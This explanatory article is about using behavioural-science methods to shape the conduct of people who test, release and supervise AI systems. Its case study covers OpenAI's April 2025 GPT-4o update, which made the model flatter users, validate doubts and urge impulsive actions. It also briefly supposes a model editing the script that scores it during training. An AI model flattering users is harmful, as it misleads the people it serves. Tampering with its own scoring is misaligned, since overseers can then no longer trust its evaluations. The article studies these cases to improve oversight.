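# Behavioural science methods in AI oversight and organisational reliability

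## Whose conduct AI oversight depends on

AI oversight is the work of checking and correcting what AI companies and their systems do, and it is done by people both inside and outside those companies. Much of the writing about it concerns the systems themselves, such as how to test a model, how to filter its output and who may hold a copy of it. But a test only helps if somebody runs it, reads the result and acts on it, and people at work skip steps, put off bad news and sign things they have not read. Behavioural scientists have studied such lapses for decades in hospitals, factories and government offices. By 2022 a few of them were proposing to use the same methods to study the people who build, release and supervise AI.

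Those people work for different kinds of organisation. Developers train AI models, and deployers, which might be banks or hospitals, use AI systems in their own work or services.

### From training run to daily use

Suppose a developer trains a language model, and a hospital group later buys access to it to draft replies to patients' messages. For oversight to work, at least seven people along the way must each do something that a bystander could see and count.

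A researcher watches the training run. If the model starts doing something nobody intended, such as editing the script that scores it, she records it in a shared log the same day. An evaluation engineer then tests the finished model. Several large developers publish a safety framework, a policy on which model capabilities require which safeguards. The engineer's job is to run every test the framework requires on the version that will ship, and to record both failures and passes. The release manager withholds sign-off while any required result is missing. An executive can overrule her, so it is important to check whether he gives written reasons when he launches against the safety team's advice.

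Outside the company, an auditor chooses which test records to inspect instead of accepting the company's selection. A regulator who receives an incident report sends follow-up questions before the deadline for doing so. At the hospital group, a nurse reviewing a draft opens the patient's record and compares the two before she approves the draft. She may have dozens waiting, nearly all of them fine. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, sets in under these conditions.

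Good intentions are a poor guide to these actions. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 empirical studies of people who work on AI in companies. Studies from 2019 to 2022 often found developers who saw no link between their own work and matters such as fairness or explainability. Later studies mostly found people who could explain why such things matter but did not always prioritise them in daily work, a gap the reviewers attribute largely to the organisations they work in. In a small case study recounted in *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Vakkuri and colleagues interviewed staff at three Finnish healthcare start-ups and found a similar gap. One answer about accountability was "Our responsibility is to keep the project on schedule", and developers recognised transparency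 as an objective but did not formally pursue it.

Deng and colleagues note that existing studies centre on machine-learning engineers, specialists in responsible AI and user-experience researchers. Much less is known about how executives, product managers, lawyers and compliance officers work, though they also shape what a company ships and are closest to the release decision.

Nobody in the chain sees all of it, either. The nurse knows little about which tests the evaluation engineer ran, and the engineer never sees the patients' messages. The review describes the same split between real companies. Those that build general-purpose models may lack the user data that application developers hold, while application developers know little about upstream design decisions.

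### Three disciplines and their neighbours

Behavioural economics studies how people's choices depart systematically from those of a fully rational, self-interested agent, and policies built on that knowledge. It looks for the causes of conduct in how people judge and choose. One common departure is present bias, the tendency to give the present too much weight relative to the future. For the release manager, the drawbacks of a delay are felt this week, whereas the accident it might prevent is remote and may never happen. A behavioural economist would change how or when she is asked to choose. A typical tool is the nudge, which changes how options are presented but leaves the options and their costs essentially unchanged. An example would be a release form set to "hold" by default.

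Governments took up this approach well before anyone suggested it for AI companies. *Interactive AI and Human Behavior* (Pi, Turkay and Bogiatzis-Gibbons, 2025) describes two examples. In 2010 the British government set up the Behavioural Insights Team, which tests policies in randomised trials before wider use, and in 2015 Barack Obama ordered US federal agencies to apply behavioural findings. The paper also gives a familiar example of conduct that differs from stated values, in which people say they worry about their personal data but then agree to terms they have not understood.

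Applied behaviour analysis means changing observable behaviour by changing what comes before and after it, with continuous measurement. Some readers will know it from its use with autistic children, but its principles are general. A behaviour analyst attributes conduct to a person's surroundings, specifically the prompts that set off an action and the consequences it has had before. If engineers were leaving failed tests out of the log, she would first count how many failures they logged each week, then look at what happened to those who logged failures and those who didn't. Perhaps the last engineer to log a failure got a tense meeting and a week of extra work, while a colleague who left one out went home on time. If so, logging will decline whatever the engineers believe about safety. She might have a manager thank engineers who log failures and take over the rescheduling that follows,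 and she would keep counting. If the count rises because of the manager's new response, that response is reinforcement, a consequence that makes the behaviour it follows more frequent.

Organisational behaviour management is applied behaviour analysis used in workplaces. It uses the same theory of what causes behaviour, and its practitioners change the things an employer controls: instructions, tools, feedback, supervision and pay.

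The two traditions also tend to collect evidence differently. Behavioural economists often randomise, for example by sending two versions of a letter to thousands of people and comparing the average responses. Behaviour analysts more often measure the same few people repeatedly, before and after a change. This matters for AI because a developer may have only a handful of people who approve releases, too few for a useful randomised trial but enough to follow week by week.

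The table uses the unlogged test failures as a shared example and also covers three lines of work that readers could confuse with the behavioural ones.

| Approach | Where practitioners look for the problem | What they change or produce | With unlogged test failures, they might |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural economics | Predictable departures from rational choice | How and when choices appear | Make the test software log every run unless the engineer opts out |
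| Applied behaviour analysis | Prompts before an action and consequences after it | Those prompts and consequences | Count logged failures and change what follows each one |
| Organisational behaviour management | The same, as a workplace arranges them | Feedback, supervision and rewards | Show each team its weekly logging rate and train managers to respond well |
| Ordinary regulation | Missing duties or weak penalties | Legal duties and the cost of breaking them | Require complete records and fine companies that lack them |
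| Technical safety work | The model and the software around it | Training, filters, access controls | Repair the fault that the test exposed |
| Testing a model's behaviour | What the model does under given conditions | Knowledge about the model | Run more tests to see when the failure recurs |

Behavioural methods overlap with regulation, since a fine is a consequence and a regulator could require a particular default. Pi and colleagues sort current regulation into specific rules, which are clear but become outdated quickly, and broad principles, which are flexible but can be interpreted inconsistently. Both kinds still depend on a company's staff complying, which is where behavioural methods apply.

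Technical safety work focuses on the model. *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* describes the governance approach that shares this focus, which includes better testing and evaluation, safeguards on a model's inputs and outputs, and limits on access to its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

Testing a model's behaviour is the work most easily confused with studying the people who oversee AI, because the two share nearly the same vocabulary. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Align AI & Human Behaviour* (2025) uses the term "machine psychology" for applying the methods of behavioural science to AI systems. Researchers vary a model's inputs and record what it does, without needing to see its inner workings. *AI Behavioral Science* (2025), a research agenda from Stanford University, covers the biases of AI systems, the use of AI in research on human behaviour,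 and what happens when people and AI interact. An evaluation engineer may learn from such work that a model misbehaves, but whether she reports it is a question about her own conduct.

### Where the proposal came from

In 2022 Alexander Saeri, a behavioural scientist who had worked with government departments and large organisations, argued that any measure meant to make AI safer works through what particular people then do, so its designers should ask who needs to do what differently. In his experience, most organisations don't ask this. They educate, pay or punish as they always have, without investigating what influences the behaviour they want, and later discover that they misjudged those influences. His worked example was development teams at mid-size AI firms keeping records for outside auditors. He chose mid-size firms because there are at least tens of them and he thought the methods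 work best at scale. This is a difficulty for anyone most concerned with the few companies at the frontier, though he added that other behavioural methods may suit a single organisation better.

In October 2022, Caroline Friedman Levy and Matthew Facciani approached the question through ethics in *Human-Shaped Hole in AI Oversight*. Levy is a clinical psychologist who works on putting evidence-based policy into practice, and Facciani trained as a sociologist. They observed that ethicists largely agreed on what AI companies should do: include a wider range of people in decisions, document systems fully, and consider ethics at every stage. But they found research lacking on how to get companies to do these things, and wrote that there had been "virtually no efforts" to apply behavioural science to carrying out the principles. They found this odd because technology companies expertly use the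 same science on customers, making it easy to buy and hard to unsubscribe. Their model for a better use was the painted line down the middle of a road, a small change to the surroundings that altered how everyone drives.

Levy (2022), in *Applying Behavioral Science to the Implementation of AI Ethics Frameworks*, made the same argument to a US advisory committee on AI. Both pieces are advocacy. The claim of "virtually no efforts" was an impression, not based on a survey of companies, and the road markings example shows only that a cheap change can work in one setting.

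Larger institutions have since written a good deal about behavioural science and AI, but mostly about other groups of people. *Behavioural science*, a page from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), is about public servants who use AI and citizens who receive services through it. One of its cases is a British toolkit for spotting hidden risks in routine AI use. The Cabinet Office applied the toolkit to a deployment among 6,000 government staff, where it helped identify biased messaging and a feeling among staff that AI was replacing them. Another case, from Canada, tested whose financial advice retail investors would follow, and a human adviser using AI did best. The OECD's approach to companies is more conventional. A February 2026 post listed in its *AI Risk & Accountability* presents due diligence guidance on managing risks and meeting international standards.

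The Behavioural Insights Team (2025) divided its programme into four parts: augmenting what AI can do, explaining why people adopt or resist it, aligning its design with human psychology, and adapting society to it. In its work on alignment, the team recommends that companies building applications measure psychological effects on users and test whether their products could manipulate people. It refers to developers as the people who fine-tune models. The team's *Adapt AI & Human Behaviour* (2025) describes how casual AI use at work becomes a habit, then a routine that the organisation finds hard to change, and warns that people tend to stop checking once an answer looks plausible.

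That warning applies directly to the nurse in the hospital example, but much less to the release manager or the executive. Pi and colleagues have a similar focus. They want regulators to study how relationships between users and AI systems develop over time. They drew their proposals from a workshop of 13 specialists, most of whom did not build AI tools.

### What anyone has tested inside AI companies

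Few published studies have tested behavioural methods in AI oversight. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues collected, 106 used interviews, 28 used surveys, 26 used workshops and two ran controlled experiments. The collection covers peer-reviewed work up to August 2025, so it would miss later trials and anything a company ran privately. Most of the studies also concern older predictive systems, and Deng and colleagues call for research on generative AI at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. The scarcity of published tests does not prove that behavioural methods fail there.

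Some companies have changed the consequences of safety-related work without testing the change in a trial. The review cites studies in which good documentation counts towards practitioners' performance targets, and its authors think this has kept people documenting even though it is laborious. Behaviour analysts would recognise the technique, but would want to know how much people documented before the change and whether the records were useful. Practitioners in other studies feared that documentation was becoming a compliance exercise.

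The closest experiment on AI work itself also concerned documentation. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) describes DocML, a tool that nudges data scientists to fill in a model card, a short public description of a model and its limits. Participants received two programming notebooks, each with an incomplete, low-quality card, and had to either select a model or change one and update its card. The experiment was a fair test of the tool, but it cannot show what people would do under a launch deadline with a manager waiting.

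The evidence from Google comes from a real workplace, but it is of a weaker kind. *Engaging Engineering Teams Through Moral Imagination* (2023) describes a four-step workshop, developed with teams at the company, that encourages engineers to treat the ethics of their work as part of the job. *Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration* (2026) draws failure modes and design principles from 70 such workshops. These lessons are useful to future facilitators, but they do not show how many teams would have changed without the workshops.

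Randomised trials are possible inside a deployer. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reports one with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap Inc., all of whom had Microsoft's Copilot assistant. The experimenters randomly assigned pairs of employees either to follow a structured routine for using the assistant together and then take training that presented AI as a "thought partner", or to work as they liked and take standard technical training. They used a language model to grade document quality and asked participants about their experience and beliefs. They did not measure whether participants caught the assistant's mistakes, so the trial provides no direct evidence about oversight. A company could use much the same design to measure this.

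The habits of the research field may be one reason for the shortage. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Respondents broadly agreed that research with human subjects is valuable, but many lacked the time, money or access to participants, and those with technical backgrounds tended to value it less. The survey was mainly about studying AI's effects on people, and only one interviewee worked in industry, so it only partly explains the lack of trials on companies' own staff. Access is probably the harder obstacle. Deng and colleagues suggest placing researchers inside companies for long periods, which requires the companies' consent.

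## Finding out why an unsafe practice persists

A manager who learns that engineers are leaving failed tests out of the log will probably book a training session or send a reminder. Training helps engineers who don't know how to log a failure, but it does little for those who know how and have found that logging one leads to a tense meeting. Echeverria and Wilder (2023), in *The Performance Diagnostic Checklist and Its Variants*, call the first a "can't do" problem and the second a "won't do" problem. Behaviour analysts try to establish which one they face before they change anything. They use functional assessment, which identifies the prompts and consequences that keep a behaviour going.

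### The three-term contingency

Behaviour analysts call what comes before a behaviour the antecedent and what follows it the consequence. The three together make up the three-term contingency. Suppose a safety test fails late in the afternoon before a launch meeting (the antecedent). The engineer reruns it until it passes and logs only the pass (the behaviour). The meeting goes ahead and she goes home on time (the consequence). If escaping an unpleasant evening leads her to do the same more often, the escape counts as reinforcement, even though nobody gave her anything. Her manager may also strengthen the practice, without knowing about it, by praising the team for staying on schedule.

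She may sincerely believe that hiding a failure could one day hurt somebody, but that harm is remote and uncertain, while the free evening is immediate and certain. Organisational behaviour management compares such consequences using PIC/NIC analysis, which Echeverria and Wilder describe. Its users list the consequences of an action and mark each as positive or negative, immediate or future, and certain or uncertain. They expect the immediate and certain consequences to have the most influence.

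An unsafe practice can persist because most people who follow it never experience the bad outcome. Suppose, as an invented example, that a full rerun of the tests takes two hours, and that skipping it leads once in 500 times to a serious incident, months later, that loses 5,000 hours of work. Each skip then saves two hours but loses ten on average. Yet an engineer who skips 100 times has about an 82% chance of seeing no incident. If she sees none, all she has experienced is saving two hours each time, so she has no reason to stop. Present bias, which behavioural economists would look for here, makes the problem worse, but it would exist without that bias.

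This is a tendency with exceptions. People obey warning signs about dangers they have never experienced, and much of what employers do to influence staff relies on stated rules. Echeverria and Wilder describe the PIC/NIC tool without testing its central assumption, so an analyst should treat it as a guide to where to look first.

### From complaint to tested cause

An assessment starts with a description of the behaviour precise enough for two observers to agree on whether it happened. "Careless about logging" is too vague, so an assessor might instead write "a test run failed and the shared log had no entry for it by midnight". Two people can then score the same 50 runs separately and divide the number on which they agree by the total. If they agree on 46, agreement is 92%. If agreement is much lower, a later change in the figures might only reflect a change of observer.

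Next the analyst measures a baseline before anyone intervenes, such as the share of failures logged each week for six weeks. She also records what happens before and after each failure. Suppose launch meetings went ahead on time after nine of ten unlogged failures but after only three of ten logged ones. She needs both figures because if meetings nearly always went ahead on time whatever the engineers logged, keeping to the schedule could hardly explain why they hide failures.

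The gap suggests that engineers may leave failures out because logging them creates rescheduling work. To test this, the analyst might have the release office take over that work for two of the four evaluation teams, and for the other two a month later. If logging rises in each pair of teams only after their own change, the rescheduling work was probably the cause. If logging doesn't change, the company has avoided a useless reform, and she goes back to her notes for another explanation.

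Most workplace assessments do not test causes experimentally. Echeverria and Wilder call experimental testing the gold standard, but note that it can interfere with running a business and that it is often hard to isolate one influence in an organisation. Watching people work is easier but takes time. Asking people is the quickest method and may be the least accurate. It is also what researchers usually do, if they assess at all. An earlier review they cite found that only 28% of studies in the field's main journal between 2000 and 2015 used any assessment before intervening. One explanation they report is that many interventions worked well enough without an assessment.

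### Two workplace tools

The Performance Diagnostic Checklist, published in 2000, is a set of 20 questions for finding out why a performance problem persists. A consultant usually puts them to the supervisor of the people concerned. The questions cover the clarity of instructions, the equipment and processes, the employees' knowledge and skills, and the consequences of doing the job well or badly. Each "no" counts as a concern. Practitioners normally choose a remedy for the area with the most concerns, though some address every area where at least half the answers are "no". A later safety version covers the same four areas, with the questions reworded to be about unsafe practices.

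If the supervisor answers "no" to several questions about the consequences of logging failures and to none about skills, that would be a reason to cancel the training session. But his answers may be biased if he is the one who calls the tense meetings. Echeverria and Wilder think supervisors are generally the right people to ask, but accept that employees may have unique insight into their own work. An AI company would be sensible to ask both and compare their answers.

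The checklist can be tested by comparing a remedy that matches its findings with one that doesn't. A small trial did this at a clinic for children with intellectual disabilities, where three employees were not reliably washing their hands before sessions. The safety version of the checklist pointed to a lack of prompts and information. The researchers first tried extra hand sanitiser, which the checklist had not indicated, and it had no useful effect. Prompts then brought two of the three employees up to an acceptable level, and the third also needed feedback. In another trial of the safety version, graphs of their performance improved the conduct of all three landscapers, who had been using equipment unsafely. That trial did not include an unmatched remedy, so it cannot show that the diagnosis made any difference.

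Echeverria and Wilder found 28 studies of the checklist and its variants. Of the 25 that were relevant to choosing a remedy, only six also tried a remedy that the checklist had not pointed to, and the matched remedies typically did better. This evidence is encouraging but thin. The researchers often chose the unmatched remedy arbitrarily and seldom chose a strong one such as feedback, so it is unclear whether a company could skip the diagnosis and give everyone feedback. The reviewers also warn that journals may have favoured successful trials, and only seven of the 25 studies checked whether improvements lasted. Brand, Sellers and colleagues (2022), in *The Performance Diagnostic Checklist*, report acceptable reliability and validity for the version used in human services, but Wilder is also an author of that paper. The reviewed studies took place mostly in clinics, schools and shops. In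 AI oversight, they probably apply best to routine tasks with visible results, such as logging or checking a draft, and much less clearly to a decision to launch a model.

The other tool is broader. *The behaviour change wheel* (Michie, van Stralen and West, 2011) proposes that people do something only when they have the capability, opportunity and motivation to do it. Capability means the physical and psychological capacity for the action, including knowledge and skills. Opportunity covers everything outside the person that makes the action possible or prompts it, from spare time to what colleagues regard as normal. Motivation includes habits and emotions as well as deliberate plans. The model draws on a 1991 meeting of behavioural theorists and on the concepts of means, opportunity and motive in American criminal law.

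"The behaviour change wheel" surrounds its model of behaviour with nine things an intervention can do: educate, persuade, reward, threaten a penalty, train, restrict, change the surroundings, offer an example to imitate, or remove barriers. Designers are meant to consider all nine before choosing.

Michie and colleagues give the example of family doctors who don't advise patients to stop smoking, which resembles the situation of many AI staff. An earlier study had found that doctors who worried about harming the relationship with the patient gave less advice, which would suggest reducing that worry. Michie and colleagues instead looked at everything the advice depends on. Doctors know how to give it and broadly agree that they should, but they are short of time, have few reminders, and get no emotional reward for speaking up and no penalty for staying silent. An evaluation engineer could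 be in the same position, and a lecture on the importance of safety would then only repeat what she already believes.

The evidence for the model in that paper shows that people can use its categories fairly consistently. Two of its authors independently sorted the parts of an English tobacco strategy into the nine functions and agreed 88% of the time. For guidance about obesity, they agreed 79% of the time. Michie and colleagues said that research had still to establish whether the framework leads to better interventions.

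It is also unclear whether a whole company can have a motivation. *Ethical preparedness in health research and care* applies the model to "a person, group or organisation". *Institutional roles, structures, funding and research partnerships towards evidence-informed policy-making*, a survey of policymakers in Nigeria, mostly assessed institutions and placed little or nothing under capability and motivation, on the grounds that both belong to individuals. For AI oversight, it is safer to apply these terms only to individuals. An analyst can ask what a release manager knows, has time for and wants, but if she asks the same about the company, she may get an answer prepared by its public relations office.

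### Audit trails in mid-size AI firms

Saeri applies a closely related model to a hypothetical case in which mid-size AI firms keep records for outside auditors. In this case, a respected non-profit with little money has compared possible targets and chosen this one. The firms' development teams would record the source and permissions of all training data, and who might be at risk from the product.

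The non-profit then interviews the teams, surveys them or watches them work. Saeri made up the following findings to show what such research might produce. The teams know about audit trails in other industries but have never kept one for machine learning. Most train on customers' data, so they fear that detailed records would breach privacy rules. Releases are so rushed that even internal documents are out of date. Some teams like the idea of audit trails because a responsible reputation attracts staff, while others feel that small firms already have too many rules.

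Each finding suggests a different remedy. Case studies from firms that keep audit trails within privacy law would address the fear of a breach. Rushed teams need more time, dedicated staff, or a rule that managers must review the documents before a project can start. The non-profit might reach the sceptics by asking leading firms to endorse the practice.

The non-profit then has to discard options that it cannot carry out, such as fines, which it has no power to impose, and options that would probably fail. New documentation software may achieve little in firms that have no habit of documenting. A prize for the best audit trail would be easy to extend to more firms, but it might have no effect on those that never expect to win. The non-profit would pilot the remaining options before offering them widely.

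Because he invented the interviews, the example illustrates the procedure but is not evidence about real firms. Studying a large group of firms, as he prefers, also lets a researcher look for influences that most of them share and try a remedy on some while the rest serve as a comparison. An analyst at a leading developer has to study one organisation closely instead, as in the case that follows.

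### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, markedly sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week later, gives an unusually frank account of how the update passed review.

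The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. This explains the model's behaviour, but the account of the review process is more useful for understanding why people released the update. The table sets out what OpenAI reported.

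| Signal | What it indicated | Part in the release decision |
|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluations, mostly of malicious use | No failure reported | Could block a launch |
| Evaluations of hallucination and deception | No result reported | Mainly tracked progress and did not directly block launches |
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good | Counted in favour |
| Trial with a small number of users (an A/B test) | Users seemed to like the model | OpenAI's stated reason for launching |
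| Hands-on testing by experts | Some thought the model "felt" slightly off | OpenAI weighed it, then launched |
| Evaluation of sycophancy for release | None existed | None |
| Research on mirroring and emotional reliance | Under way inside the company | None, since it was not yet part of the release process |

OpenAI knew about the experts' doubts when it made the decision. It says it considered whether to hold back an update with good results because of subjective impressions alone, and it later described releasing the update as "the wrong call". The company had discussed sycophancy internally for some time, but the hands-on testing did not explicitly cover sycophancy, and some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

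By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. It also promised to treat problems with behaviour, such as deception or personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is impressionistic and user trials look good. It said it would add sycophancy tests and consider an early trial with volunteers.

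All of that is OpenAI's own report, and a diagnosis has to go beyond it. The natural diagnosis is that a good user trial led to a launch, while an expert's unease was discussed but didn't stop it. If earlier objections had ended the same way, testers would have had little reason to spend another day turning a vague feeling into a documented fault. This is an inference, since OpenAI does not say what happened to earlier objections or to the people who made them.

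The same facts fit at least two other explanations. The problem may have been in the antecedents. Sycophancy wasn't explicitly on the testers' list, so they had no prompt to look for it and no agreed name for what they felt. Or testers may feel slightly uneasy about most updates, nearly all of which turn out fine, in which case overruling them was reasonable given past experience. The earlier diagnosis would favour giving testers the power to stop a launch. But if they are uneasy about most updates, that power would mostly cause delays, and a specific test for sycophancy would do more good.

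Commercial pressure is another possible cause. In a May 2025 CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles, more than a dozen AI professionals, some of them former employees of the large companies, described tightening timelines and products taking priority over safety checks. It is therefore plausible that delaying the update would have had bad consequences for whoever approved it. However, the report is about the industry in general, and OpenAI mentions no deadline in this case. Users' approval certainly remained a powerful consequence. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, attached users protested, partly because they found its successor cold (Fortune, 2026).

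### A plausible diagnosis is still untested

OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o case lacks the detail needed for the first step of a functional assessment. OpenAI writes "we" throughout, so an outsider cannot tell who heard the testers' doubts, who had the authority to wait or who chose not to. The account also lacks a baseline, because OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year but did not say how many had gone ahead despite similar doubts.

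Later accounts tend to fill these gaps. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) stayed close to what OpenAI wrote. He thought the biggest mistake appeared to be letting automated evaluations and user trials overrule the experts. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news article on the episode, says testers "had been told" to focus on tone and style, whereas OpenAI wrote only that some testers were more concerned with these things. This small change turns the testers' own priority into an instruction from above, and anyone who accepted it would try to correct the wrong person's behaviour.

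Trained observers often get the causes of behaviour wrong, even when they watch it happen. *A systematic review of the correspondence between descriptive assessment and functional analysis* (Contreras, Tate and colleagues, 2023) compared diagnoses based on observation against the results of experimental tests, and found an exact match in 50% of comparisons. The studies come from applied behaviour analysis, so the figure does not carry over directly to AI companies. But someone working from a company's public statement has less evidence than those observers had, and already knows the outcome.

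Contreras and colleagues also found that observation was better at ruling causes out than at identifying them, and OpenAI's account can help rule some out. Some testers did notice something, which rules out the explanation that nobody did. A general lack of testing is also an unlikely cause, because the company ran several kinds of test and one of them gave the right indication.

OpenAI's remedies will not show why the unsafe practice persisted, because the company announced them together. If no similar release follows, the reason could be the new sycophancy tests, the greater weight given to testers' opinions or embarrassment over the April 2025 release. Echeverria and Wilder note the same difficulty with workplace programmes that combine several measures. A company that wants to fix a fault quickly may reasonably accept this uncertainty.

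Someone inside the company could learn more from its launch records. For each update, she could note whether a tester objected, how specific the objection was, who replied and whether the launch date moved. Updates that testers disliked but that caused no trouble matter as much as the failures, and outsiders almost never hear of them. If the records suggested that testers stop objecting when they are ignored, she could have release managers answer every objection in writing, starting with one product team and adding the others month by month. She could then check whether specific objections became more common after each team's change.

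## Observing work, giving feedback and rewarding safe practice

Once an analyst has tested an explanation for why engineers skip a step, she still has to change what they do and find out whether the change lasts. Behaviour-based safety is the best-known industrial method for this. Workers observe listed safe practices, record them and receive feedback. Factories, mines and railways have used it for decades, but nobody appears to have published a trial of it inside an AI company. The evidence comes mostly from manual work, though some evidence on feedback alone comes from medicine.

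### How a programme runs

A programme starts by choosing which practices to observe. In the American railway version that Ranney, Nelson and Coplen (2005) describe, the organisers read a site's past injury reports and make a checklist of the behaviours and conditions that commonly led to injuries. Trained workers then watch their colleagues, fill in the checklist, give feedback in a positive way and ask what makes the safe practice difficult. A steering committee studies the trends to find where people are most exposed to danger.

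*Behavioral safety interventions*, a review of how such programmes developed, reports that supervisors largely ran the early ones from the top down until the mid-1980s. Peer observation, which came later, feels less like an inspection, but it also means that friends assess each other's work.

*Surveying behavior-based safety experiences* (Geller, 2000) discusses the usual measure, which is the percentage of observed practices that people performed safely. Suppose eight evaluation engineers at an AI company agree with a safety specialist on five practices, and word each one so that two observers would give it the same mark. Over one week, the observers watch ten test runs and mark each practice safe or unsafe, leaving out any that did not arise.

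| Practice | Safe / observed, before | Safe / observed, a month later |
|---|---|---|
| Before the run, sends a request to an outside address and confirms that it fails (network isolation) | 6 / 10 | 9 / 10 |
| Records the exact model version and settings | 9 / 10 | 10 / 10 |
| Opens 20 randomly chosen transcripts (records of the model's answers) and writes a line about each | 3 / 10 | 8 / 10 |
| Logs a failed test the same day | 4 / 6 | 6 / 7 |
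| Has a colleague check any change to the scoring script | 2 / 4 | 3 / 3 |
| All practices | 24 / 40 (60%) | 36 / 40 (90%) |

A single week is a poor baseline, so the team would collect several weeks of data before changing anything. It would then put the weekly percentage on a shared chart and agree on a goal, say 85% within a month. After each observed run, the observer tells her colleague what he did safely and talks through anything he missed. If he skipped the transcripts because the viewing tool takes five minutes to load, she reports the tool as an obstacle and the manager has it fixed. When the score rises, the manager thanks the team for the specific practice that improved, hoping to reinforce it.

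The total score gives a missing version number the same weight as an unchecked network, although an AI agent with an open connection could do far more damage. A month into the programme, one run in ten still started without the isolation check, which is easy to overlook when the score is 90%. The team would do better to chart that check separately and set its goal at 100%. People also behave differently when a colleague is standing beside them. An AI company has an advantage over a mine here, because most of these steps leave software records, and an observer can later check a random sample of runs that nobody watched.

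### Trials in a bakery, two mines and 73 other sites

The classic experiment took place in a bakery with 38 employees, where Komaki, Barwick and Scott observed two departments over 25 weeks (*A behavioral approach to occupational safety*, 1978). They explained and illustrated the desired practices, then gave frequent feedback, starting in one department before the other. Safe performance rose from 70% to 96% in one department and from 78% to 99% in the other. When the researchers withdrew the programme, the figures fell to 71% and 72%.

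The staggered start and the withdrawal make this good evidence that the programme changed workers' practices, even without a separate control group. The relapse suggests that workers had not formed a habit that would last without feedback. The company later resumed the programme and its injury rate kept falling, but a plant of that size has few injuries, so the experiment is much better evidence about practices than about accidents.

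Fox, Hopkins and Anger (1987) studied more workers over a much longer period in *The Long-Term Effects of a Token Economy on Safety Performance*. In a token economy, people earn tokens for specified conduct or results and exchange them for goods. At a uranium mine in Wyoming and a coal mine in Arizona, miners received trading stamps with their monthly pay if they had avoided injuries that needed a doctor or time off work. They earned more if everyone under the same supervisor had also avoided such injuries. Committees awarded between 500 and 25,000 stamps for useful safety suggestions and for acts that prevented an accident. Families saved their stamps for goods such as microwave ovens, shotguns and cuckoo clocks. One miner's spouse drove more than 50 miles to collect missing stamps after the safety director at the Wyoming mine left them out of eight pay envelopes to see whether anyone cared.

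Days lost to injury eventually fell to about 11% of the earlier average at the uranium mine and about 2% at the coal mine. By the end of the second year, injuries that caused at least a day off work had settled at about 15% and 32% of their earlier rates. The direct costs of accidents fell by roughly 90% at both mines, and each dollar spent on stamps saved between $13 and $28. Miners also lost stamps when equipment was damaged, and a drop in this damage accounted for 80% to 90% of the saving.

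The programmes began in 1972 and 1975, so they allow a rough staggered comparison, but Fox did not plan it as an experiment. As the uranium mine's safety engineer, he designed the scheme in response to the mine's bad record, and the coal mine's managers copied it after seeing his results. Injuries at the uranium mine were already falling before the stamps were introduced. Employers also tend to act after unusually bad years, and better years often follow by chance. Fox and colleagues discuss both problems and answer that injuries stayed low for more than a decade. This makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it does not rule out ordinary improvements in mining equipment over the same years. The companies that benefited also paid for the research.

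The largest body of results comes from consultants. Krause, Seymour and Sloat (1999), in *Long-Term Evaluation of a Behavior-Based Method for Improving Safety Performance*, followed injuries at 73 sites for up to five years. Injuries fell from the baseline by an average of 26% in the first year and 69% by the fifth. The study had no control group, and the sites were clients of a consulting firm that Krause had co-founded. They made up only about a third of the 229 companies from which the sample came.

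The rising trend is weaker evidence than it looks because not every site supplied five years of data. Suppose programmes at half the sites cut injuries by 60% and lasted, while those at the other half had no effect and closed after two years. The average reduction would rise from 30% to 60% without results improving at any site. Nobody outside the study can tell how much of the real trend arose this way.

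The Centre for Reviews and Dissemination, a British body that appraised systematic reviews, was cautious about a 2006 meta-analysis by Tuncel and colleagues. Twelve of its 13 studies were simple before-and-after comparisons, and the other had a control group but no random assignment. Accidents fell in all 13, by between 2% and 87%, and the fall was statistically significant in eight. The Centre thought the studies differed too much to combine with confidence and noted that Tuncel and colleagues had done nothing to guard against publication bias, the tendency for failed trials to go unpublished.

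Control groups are hard to keep in a working company. At a shipyard, the researcher K. L. Saarela planned to start with three of the ten departments, but when the others saw the results, they demanded to join at once. The accident rate more than halved across all ten, but she no longer had a comparison group. An AI company with four evaluation teams could easily have the same problem, and would need to settle in advance the order in which the teams start.

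### What feedback does for professionals

Feedback is the part of the programme that would transfer most easily to an office. In behaviour analysis, a meta-analysis of 96 workplace applications of feedback published between 1998 and 2018 found large and very large effects. But few such studies are randomised, and their effect sizes don't translate directly into the percentages a manager would care about.

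Randomised trials in health care show much smaller gains. Ivers, Yogasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Audit and feedback*, reviewed 292 trials in which researchers measured health professionals' conduct and reported the results back to them. Desired practice rose by an average of 6.2 percentage points, weighted by trial size (plausible range 4.1 to 8.2). The median gain was only 2.7 points, and about a quarter of the outcomes did not improve.

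Doctors who prescribe drugs and order tests resemble evaluation engineers more than miners do, because they are highly trained, short of time and confident in their own judgement. If the invented team gained 6.2 percentage points, it would move from 60% to about 66%, still well short of 90%. Gains in the medical trials were larger where performance started low and where feedback was combined with other measures, so a team that also repaired its slow tools might gain more.

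Ivers and colleagues also compared trials to find which kinds of feedback worked best. Data on an individual's own practice worked better than data on a whole team. Feedback was also more effective when it compared people with the best performers or a fixed standard, involved a local colleague they knew, was given in conversation as well as in a document, and included a specific plan. The advantage of individual data creates a problem for behaviour-based safety, because organisers often leave names off the checklist so that workers will agree to take part. A company could avoid this problem by showing each engineer her own figures in private and posting only the team's.

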